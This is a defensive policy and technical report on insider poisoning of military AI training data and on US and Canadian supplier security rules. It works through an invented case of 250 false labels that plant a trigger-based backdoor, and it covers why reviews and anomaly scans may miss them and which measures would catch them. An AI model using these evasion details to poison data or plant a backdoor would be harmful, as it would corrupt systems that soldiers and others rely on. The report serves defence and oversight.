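*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that SLSA, a framework for securing software production, requires two-party review at its highest level. Approving label changes in batches takes much less time than approving each one. Reviewing the 30,000 corrections individually would take 83 hours over two months at ten seconds each, while reviewing them in 60 batches would take 15 hours at 15 minutes per batch.

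Which records the reviewer sees matters as much as how long the review takes. Suppose the intruder hides the 250 false labels in a batch of 10,000 real corrections. A reviewer who looks at 100 randomly chosen changes has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one false label. If the reviewer instead looks at 100 randomly chosen records from the whole dataset, the chance is only 2.5%. The software should therefore show approvers what has changed since the last approved version. The reviewer also has to recognise that a label is wrong, which can be hard in a blurred image taken from high above.

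Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filters that remove bad data by planting records that the filters should catch. A labelling team could test its reviewers the same way, by putting 20 deliberately wrong labels in a batch. The team would have to keep a list of these labels and remove them before training.

### Access controls and trusted infrastructure

The agencies base access controls on a classification of the data by sensitivity and the protection it needs. A team could easily take sensitivity to mean secrecy, as the Air Force administrator in the 2020 audit did, and give unclassified images light protection. Banerjee and Aarne focus on who can modify a dataset, whether or not it is secret. They also suggest write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting a saved file. The intruder would then have to save the 250 false labels as a new version, and the old labels would survive.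 The team would still have to make sure the training program used the right version.

For trusted infrastructure, the agencies recommend zero trust, which means the system checks that every access request is authorized, even if it comes from inside the network. They also recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer where other software cannot read or alter data during processing.

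The standard that Help Net Security describes, developed by the company OPAQUE, uses similar hardware to protect a finished model. The model's weights stay encrypted until the machine proves which software it is running. Before releasing the decryption key, a separate service checks that proof, including whether it is recent and whether anyone has revoked the certificates. The model's owner can also withdraw access later. Physical attacks on such chips exist, however. The standard's public demonstration also uses simulated evidence, so passing it does not show whether a particular machine is secure.

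A team could use the same method to release training data only to an approved program. That would stop someone from tampering with the program, but the program would still train on the 250 false labels if they were in the approved dataset.

### Comparing with an offline copy

An offline copy is a backup on disks disconnected from every network. If the contractor made one on 1 May, it can compare the labels in the copy with those on the server, and nobody can use a stolen key to influence the result. On 30 June the comparison would show 30,250 differences. Reviewers could use the log to attribute 30,000 of them to current staff and 250 to someone who had left. Without the log, they would have to look at all 30,250.

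What each measure detects depends on which credentials the intruder has and whether the change came after the engineer left. The last column of the table covers the case in which the engineer altered and approved the labels in April, while still an employee.

| Measure | Intruder has the account only | Intruder has the account and signing key | Engineer altered the labels in April |
|---|---|---|---|
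| Comparison with a separately stored hash | Finds a change | Finds a change, unless the program accepts any newly signed hash | Misses it if the stored hash is from after the change |
| Signature | Rejects the new version | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Append-only log | Shows changes by a leaver | Shows changes by a leaver | Shows what looks like normal work |
| Revocation with trusted timestamps | Adds nothing, as there is no new signature | Rejects the version once the team sets the right cut-off | Accepts it |
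| Second approver | Blocks the change | Blocks it unless the approver agrees without looking | May notice the wrong labels |
| Offline copy from 1 May | Finds all 250 | Finds all 250 | Misses them, though a copy from March would show them |

If nobody knew that the engineer's access was still open, only the second approver could have stopped the intruder who had both credentials. The April case is the hardest because the engineer was authorised to change and sign the data.

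### Searching the data and watching the model

The agencies also suggest ways to find or dilute bad records without knowing who changed them. Some of these methods would do little against a small, deliberate change.

The NSA guidance recommends that teams scan for unusual records before training. The 250 mislabelled images are ordinary pictures of trucks, and "bus" is an ordinary label, so only the combination is wrong. The contractor could run an older model over the whole set and list the labels it disagrees with. If the older model is right 95% of the time, the list would have about 50,000 entries, and reviewers would have to find the 250 among them.

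Another suggestion is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The agencies suggest this only when there are few poisoned examples, but in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean text did not protect language models even then. The agencies also suggest combining several models, so that a fault in one has less effect. This helps only if the models learn from different data, because if the contractor trains them all on the same archive, they may all learn the same false labels.

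The agencies' rule of thumb for models in use is that a slow decline in performance probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt decline is more likely to come from an attack. A backdoor may cause neither, because it stays hidden until its trigger appears.

### Recording and repeating a training run

Even if the archive is intact, someone may alter the copy that the training program reads. If an intruder changed 250 labels on the training machine an hour before a run and restored them afterwards, the archive's root, signatures and log would all look correct.

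A full record of the run could reveal the change. Banerjee and Aarne propose saving a snapshot at every training step, which could include the weights before and after the step, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They acknowledge this would probably need far too much storage. Suppose the program saves 12 bytes per weight, enough for the weight itself and two running averages that many training methods use. For a vehicle detector with 25 million weights, each snapshot takes 300 megabytes, and 100,000 steps take 30 terabytes. A language model with 7 billion weights would need 8,400 terabytes for the same number of steps. If the team saves only every thousandth step, the totals fall to 30 gigabytes and 8.4 terabytes, which most projects could store.

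If fewer snapshots were saved, an investigator has to recompute the steps between them, which requires reproducible training. If a second run on the approved data gives a different model, something other than that data may have gone into the first. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run, as is common with large ones, may struggle to rule out foul play. Repeating the full run also doubles the computing required. A small detector that trains on one machine is much better suited to this check than a large language model.

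A cheaper option is for the training program to hash each batch as it reads it and send the hashes to the append-only log. The hashes of the altered batches would then not match the archive. This works only if nobody has tampered with the training program, and an enclave would help ensure that.

After training, the team can hash and sign the weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against someone secretly swapping a model for a poisoned one. Checking the weights this way is harder during training because they change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

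### Tools for signing, and what they cost

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists several current tools that teams can use instead of building these systems from scratch. Sigstore has a project for signing machine-learning models, and the Open Source Security Foundation publishes a model-signing standard that works with ordinary keys, ordinary certificates or Sigstore's short-lived certificates. NVIDIA uses that standard to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. CycloneDX, a format for listing software components, can also describe the models and datasets that went into a system.

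A signature applies only to the exact files someone signed. After training, developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs on smaller machines such as drones. Compression and fine-tuning both change the weights and therefore the hash, so the team has to sign each new version and record which original it came from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that signatures are harder to organise when several organisations contribute to one model. It proposes checking models on GPUs because of the models' size. *Sentry* (2025), which covers signing both datasets and models, also concentrates on faster hashing.

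Hashing the contractor's dataset takes little time or storage. If each image is two megabytes, the set is two terabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second finishes in just over half an hour. The complete hash tree takes up about 64 megabytes. Hashing an archive of 89 terabytes, as large as the data Wang deleted in Beijing, would take about a day on one such computer, or less if the work is split among several.

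Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than older ones. In a comparison by the internet company Cloudflare, a signature takes 64 bytes with Ed25519 (a common older method), 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA and 7,856 bytes with one version of SLH-DSA. Signing each of the million records separately would produce 64 megabytes, 2.4 gigabytes or 7.9 gigabytes of signatures, respectively. That version of SLH-DSA also takes about 14,000 times as much processor time to sign as ML-DSA. If the team signs only the root of the hash tree, it needs one signature for the whole set, so the differences in size and signing time hardly matter.

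Keeping every version of the images could be expensive, but labels are small. At 200 bytes each, a million labels take up 200 megabytes, and a full copy for every day of the year takes 73 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A team that can keep image backups for only 30 days can still keep its label history for years.

The staff time these measures take may be harder to accept. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of them slow developers down, and that this keeps companies from adopting them. Waiting a day for a second signature is a nuisance for a team that releases a model every few weeks. A small project could start with separately stored hashes, daily copies of the labels and a nightly check of the log against the staff list, none of which delays anyone's work.

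### Recovering after a change

When the administrator finds the open account on 30 June, the team first closes it, revokes the signing key with a cut-off of 1 May and pauses training. The team should copy the logs before repairing anything, because the repairs will add entries and may overwrite evidence.

The team then looks for the last version it can trust. In the example this is the version from 1 May, which has a valid signature with a trusted timestamp from before the cut-off and matches the offline copy. If investigators suspect that the engineer made harmful changes before leaving, they have to review the engineer's earlier work or go back to an older version. If the log is missing but the team has about 60 daily copies and knows of one false label, it can find the day the label changed in about six checks, starting with the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the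 change, and so on.

Restoring the version from 1 May would also discard 30,000 good corrections. If the log is complete, the team can start from that version and reapply every change that current staff made. Otherwise, it must either lose two months of work or review it all again. The team should also check whether the account changed anything else, such as processing code or labelling instructions.

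Next, the team has to find the affected models. If each model's record includes the root of the dataset it was trained on, the team can find the model trained on 20 May by searching for the root signed on 12 May. The team also has to search for the roots of later versions of the dataset, which contain the same false labels, and find any models that other teams derived from an affected one.

Many organisations do not keep such records. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that investigators who do not know a model's history cannot tell whether a fault began in that model, in the model it was derived from or during fine-tuning. Cisco's toolkit compares two models' designs and weights to determine whether they share an origin. It works on transformers, the design behind most language models, so it will not help with many older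 image detectors. It also cannot show which version of a dataset a model was trained on. If the contractor has no training records, it has to treat every model it trained after 12 May as suspect.

If all the trucks in the 250 altered records have the same marking, the marking is probably a trigger, and the team can test the suspect model on other images that show it. The results can help military units judge which of the model's past reports may have been wrong, but they will not make the model safe to keep.

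The team then retrains on the repaired data. It should start from weights that predate 12 May, because fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data might weaken a backdoor without removing it. The team should also check the test images, since some of them may have false labels. Retraining may take a day or so for a small detector, but for a large language model it could take weeks and cost more than all the preventive measures together.

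Until the new model is ready, units have to use an older release or work without a model. An older release may be worse in some conditions, such as snow, but commanders may reasonably prefer that known weakness to a possible backdoor. Withdrawing the suspect model can also take time, because it may be running on vehicles or servers that are out of contact. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hashes of models in use with those of the approved versions. Once someone can reach the machines, this comparison would show which ones still have the May model.

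## US law and contract rules for defence AI suppliers

The NSA-led guidance on training data is voluntary, but many of the companies it addresses are already required by contract to revoke access when someone leaves. That requirement comes from general cybersecurity rules, which mainly aim to keep information secret. In December 2025 Congress told the DoD to add rules for AI that also cover tampering, but set no deadline for suppliers to comply.

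### What suppliers must do when someone leaves

In 2020 the auditors used two NIST lists, SP 800-53 for federal systems and SP 800-171 for contractors' systems, and both cover departing staff.

SP 800-53 is the more detailed. Its control PS-4 applies when someone's job ends, and requires the organisation to disable the person's access, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview, collect cards and equipment, and keep its own access to whatever the person managed. PS-4 is the control missing from the tables in the DoD's 2025 guide to AI security. Another control, AC-2, requires organisations to tell account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs. An optional addition to AC-2 requires them to close accounts that have been idle for a set time.

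SP 800-171 is much shorter. The DoD enforces Revision 2, under which contractors must protect their systems during and after staff terminations and transfers (requirement 3.9.2) and disable usernames and other identifiers after a defined period of inactivity (3.5.6). Requirement 3.9.2 does not mention keys or tokens, but NIST's companion guide for assessors includes a check that the contractor also revoked the person's credentials. NIST also notes that an organisation may want to disable an account before telling an employee about a dismissal, which Opexus did not do for Muneeb Akhter.

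Neither list sets a deadline in hours or days, so each organisation chooses its own. A company that allows a week to close accounts can follow its own rule and still leave a dismissed engineer able to change labels during that time. The rule on idle accounts also does not cover a former engineer's cloud key if a nightly script still uses it.

### How CMMC checks contractors

DoD contracts have required companies to follow SP 800-171 since the end of 2017, but for years the department mostly took their word that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is its programme for checking compliance. The table compares the checks the DoD had planned with those in force in December 2026.

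| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Planned check | Check in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: unpublished information that the government provides, or that a company produces for it, under a contract | 15 | The company assesses itself every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information: information that is not classified but that law or policy lets agencies restrict | 110 | For many contracts, an outside assessor every three years | The company assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year |
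| 3 | Controlled information in the most sensitive programmes | 134 | Government assessors every three years | Not in use |

The 15 requirements at Level 1 do not mention departing staff. They do limit access to authorised users, so a company breaks them if a former worker's account still works, but it has no specific duty to look for such accounts.

At Level 2 a company can pass conditionally and finish some requirements within 180 days. Which requirements can wait depends on the programme's scoring rules. A company may postpone the requirement on idle accounts, which is worth one point, but must meet the requirement on leavers, which is worth the maximum of five, before it can pass.

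Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and the second phase, outside assessments, was due to start a year later. On 13 July 2026 the DoD, now called the Department of War on its website, suspended the second phase. It said it would rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" while a task force reviewed the programme. Under an acquisition memo of 3 September, contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The security requirements stayed in force.

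The task force's 60-day deadline fell in mid-September, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address CMMC's long-standing problems, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports. At the November hearing MeriTalk covered, witnesses still described the pause as a chance to change the programme.

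### Suppliers and data that may fall outside the rules

A contract includes CMMC terms when the DoD expects the supplier to handle one of the two protected kinds of information, according to *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The definitions of both kinds depend on whether the information is public or restricted, not on how much harm an altered copy could do.

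If a company trains a vehicle detector on photographs from public websites, the photographs are not protected information, but the labels it adds to them for the DoD may be, because it produces the labels under the contract and does not intend to publish them. The rules may cover a server that holds both. If the company stores the photographs separately, a former employee's access to them may not break any contract term. The Air Force and Army projects in the 2020 audit used public data and protected it lightly for much the same reason.

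A company that builds one of the largest general-purpose models may have collected its training text before the DoD became a customer, in which case the text is not information the company handles for the government. CMMC would cover the documents that soldiers later give the model, but probably not the original training text, even though a few hundred altered documents in that text can plant a backdoor in the model.

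CMMC exempts purchases that consist only of commercial off-the-shelf products. It also doesn't cover classified work, but the government's separate security rules for that work are stricter and require contractors to run insider-threat programmes. In an "other transaction" agreement, such as the one for the NGC2 prototype, the usual clauses apply only if officials include them.

### What Congress required in the 2026 defence act

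Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with the security of military AI.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the DoD's own conduct. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides code in a saved model, as former ByteDance staff accuse Tian Keyu of doing. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to stop anyone corrupting or manipulating them without authority.

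U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more important for suppliers. It tells the DoD to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to change its contract rules so that suppliers must follow the framework. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- insider threats and other risks from the DoD's workforce;
- risks in the supply chain, including data poisoning;
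- deliberate tampering with AI systems;
- accidental exposure or theft of systems and data;
- continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places data poisoning under section 1512, but it is in section 1513 of the act.

The definition in section 1513 closes much of the gap in CMMC. It covers an AI system that the DoD acquires and "all associated components" of its development, including source code, model weights, training methods, evaluation software and "data used in the development of such system". The data doesn't have to be secret, so the public photographs in the vehicle detector's training set would count. On a plain reading, so would the text used to train a commercial language model that the DoD buys. The section also applies to companies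 with a contract "or other agreement" with the DoD, which should include other transactions.

It is less certain whether the definition covers subcontractors, because it refers to companies that enter into an agreement with the DoD, and a labelling firm may have a contract only with another company. The new contract rules could require main contractors to pass the duties down to subcontractors, as CMMC does. Otherwise, the rules will not cover some of the people with write access to training data.

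The framework must be proportionate to the harm that could result from stealing or tampering with the technology. It must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, with the strictest requirements offering protection similar to that of national security systems. These two instructions can conflict. A small model that detects vehicles in drone video is far from the most capable AI, and few people would want to steal it, but a false label in its training data could affect what soldiers shoot at. Such models will get enough protection only if the DoD treats tampering as a separate risk from theft.

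Congress wanted the DoD to build on existing rules, such as CMMC, where feasible. It also required the department to weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits. Closing a former employee's accounts should pass this test, because it takes some of an administrator's time but doesn't delay training. Requiring a second approval for every batch of labels slows a team down, so the DoD might reasonably require it only for models whose errors could kill people.

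### Deadlines in 2026 and the next defence bill

The policy under section 1512 and an update to Congress on section 1513 were both due by 16 June 2026. A report reviewing the DoD's AI security practices was due by 31 August. Whether the department met these deadlines is unconfirmed. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and the act does not require the DoD to publish them, so the lack of a public copy would not show that either was late.

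Neither the framework itself nor the new contract rules have a deadline, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), which compares them with CMMC. That programme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020. The DoD proposed the programme's main rule in December 2023 and finished it in October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025), and the matching contract rule followed in September 2025. The process took almost six years from the act to the first self-assessments. At that pace, AI suppliers would come under section 1513 in late 2031. It may go faster because the DoD can reuse much of CMMC, but the department is now rewriting CMMC as well.

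Section 6601 of the act, which covers the intelligence agencies, also requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance would give suppliers more advice but would not bind them.

Congress was considering several related proposals for the fiscal 2027 act. In May a House subcommittee proposed a DoD programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), another note from Wiley. The programme would protect people who report problems. In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks, according to the U.S. Senate record.

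The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Ronny Jackson of Texas, would have the DoD advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access, auditing and detecting unusual activity. The advice would have to identify which roles and training systems need extra protection, but the amendment states that contractors don't have to adopt it.

By contrast, language in the defence bill would *require* AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to the description of an undated Fox television interview, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The description does not identify the provision. Any of these proposals could still change or be dropped, because Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final act in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

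### S. 5601, a bill on insider threats at AI suppliers

On 29 September 2026 Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee in early October. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it or get its contents into another act.

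The bill would cover only companies that have, or are seeking, DoD contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or for services that use them. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

Covered companies would report their policies on vetting staff, reducing insider threats, controlling access and securing their supply chains. They would also report how they prevent people from stealing or tampering with models and weights, and any known or suspected incidents of espionage, unauthorised access, sabotage or manipulation. A company would submit all this with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. It would have 72 hours to notify the DoD of anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services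 committees.

The notification duty grew out of Gillibrand's June bill, S. 4656. According to the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), that bill listed insider threats and "compromised personnel" among the ways a reportable incident could occur. Small Wars Journal notes that it also required companies to report poisoned training data. According to The Vanguard USA, S. 5601 refers to models and weights and does not mention training data separately, though a poisoned dataset could count as sabotage or manipulation of a model.

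The table applies the three sets of rules to four invented suppliers. The last two columns are predictions because the DoD has not yet written the contract rules for section 1513 and Congress may amend S. 5601.

| Supplier | CMMC | Section 1513 | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading language model, with $200 million in DoD contracts | Only for protected information it handles | Covered | Covered |
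| Specialist firm with a $20 million DoD contract to label drone video | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Subcontractor that cleans the same video | Covered if it receives protected information | Depends on whether main contractors must pass the duties down | Not covered |
| Start-up that trains a detector on public photographs under an "other transaction" | Depends on the agreement | Covered | Not covered |

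S. 5601 would therefore cover the largest companies but leave out many of the smaller firms that label and process military data. This scope fits its sponsors' concern with foreign spies at the leading AI laboratories, but it addresses the risk from unrevoked credentials less well, because a small subcontractor's forgotten key may open the same archive as a large company's.

The reporting periods would also help less than they seem to, because the 72 hours start only when a contractor finds the problem. In the invented case of the 250 altered labels, the contractor found the open account on 30 June, so the DoD would hear by 3 July, seven weeks after the change. A standard DoD contract clause already requires contractors with controlled information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it did not make anyone notice intrusions sooner. Recertification every 90 days might, but only if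 companies check their accounts before they sign. The court order proposed for Illuminate Education would require such a check every quarter, whereas S. 5601, as The Vanguard USA describes it, would require reports on policies and known incidents.

### Why some want binding rules

In a letter to the defence secretary in October 2026, Banks argued that a malicious insider at an AI company could reveal how the military uses a model, steal its weights or insert a backdoor, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He accepted that the leading companies have security programmes but argued that they could not deal with a threat of this scale alone. He asked the DoD to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access to them. He cited the example of a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage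 in January. That case was about theft, and the letter did not identify a new incident at any of the DoD's AI suppliers.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an insider could poison the data or code behind the next generation of models, and that the harm could build up over time and be hard to detect. They recommend that developers report how many people hold each level of access, how the company monitors them and what stops misuse. These reports should go to regulators in confidence, since a published list of safeguards could help a malicious insider.

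A count of people at each level of access would be useful for offboarding because it could reveal unexplained access that a written policy on leavers would not. If a company reports that 40 people can change its training archive but its staff list shows only 35 with a reason to, someone has to explain the other five.

AI developers already have some reporting duties under state law. As Delaney and colleagues explain, California requires the largest ones to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. S. 5601 would require faster and more specific reports, but the big laboratories already do similar reporting, which weakens the argument that it would burden them.

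### Whether a written duty is enough

Suppliers have often failed to follow rules that already bound them, as happened at Illuminate and at both AI contractors in the 2020 audit. Self-assessment does not solve this. In 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle a federal case over its cybersecurity. The company had scored itself 104 out of 110 under the DoD's system. A consultant later put the score at −142, but the company left the old figure in the DoD's database for almost a year. The settlement gives managers a financial reason to avoid false scores, but an honest company can still be wrong about its user accounts, as the administrator in the 2020 audit was about session locks.

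The evidence therefore supports outside checks more strongly than new duties, but the DoD suspended outside checks in July. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the assessors who would have carried them out asked how the department will now prove that its suppliers follow federal policy. The assessors stood to earn money from the checks, but their question is fair, and Kirsten Davies, the DoD's chief information officer, conceded that the department still had to resolve it.

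### Cost, delay and paperwork

Davies gave cost as the main reason for the pause. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, she said CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. Harper reports that the DoD received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half favoured a pause and some reform.

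The head of a five-person company told a House hearing on 18 November that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for Level 2, or almost $40,000 per employee, MeriTalk reported. The quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. If the company's security fell short of its contract, it would have to pay part of that amount even without an outside assessment. But a small labelling firm facing such a bill might give up defence work, leaving the DoD dependent on fewer suppliers.

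Much of the cost comes from uncertainty about what needs protection. Witnesses at the hearing said that inconsistent markings lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. One of them said the CMMC task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs. However, if the DoD stops marking ordinary training images as controlled, suppliers will sensibly spend less on keeping them secret but may also stop guarding them against changes. The DoD could avoid this by setting a separate, lighter requirement for the integrity of any data used to train a military model.

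Two witnesses proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could handle sensitive files without storing them. This would suit labelling well, because the organisation running the workspace could cut off a departing labeller's access itself, and the labeller's employer would have fewer copies and keys to track. The employer would still need to report the departure.

Davies also objected that an assessment captures only one moment. Harper quotes her as saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She is right about departing staff, because an assessor who finds every account in order cannot know about an engineer who resigns later that week, and the next assessment may be three years away. The self-assessments that remain have the same limitation. Comparing accounts with the staff list every night would come much closer to the continuous checking she wants.

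The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, says the programme is led by industry and is not bureaucratic, but it supports cutting duplicate paperwork and unnecessary costs. Despite the pause, 78.2% of respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than those that don't.

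### Canada's supplier certification

Canada is introducing a similar programme and, unlike the United States, still plans to start outside assessments. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) describes three levels. At Level 1, suppliers assess themselves every year against 13 controls. At Level 2, an accredited outside body assesses them against 98 controls, and at Level 3, the defence department assesses them against more than 130. Level 1 began appearing in some contracts in summer 2026, and Level 2 is due to follow from spring 2027.

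The Canadian standard is based on Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which NIST published in 2024. That version explicitly requires an organisation to revoke a leaver's credentials as well as disable their access, so Canadian suppliers have a clearer instruction than American ones. Like CMMC, though, the Canadian standard is meant to protect sensitive information that the government shares with contractors, so a supplier that trains a model only on public images might not need certification to protect them. Canada may also face the same complaints about cost once small firms have to pay outside assessors.
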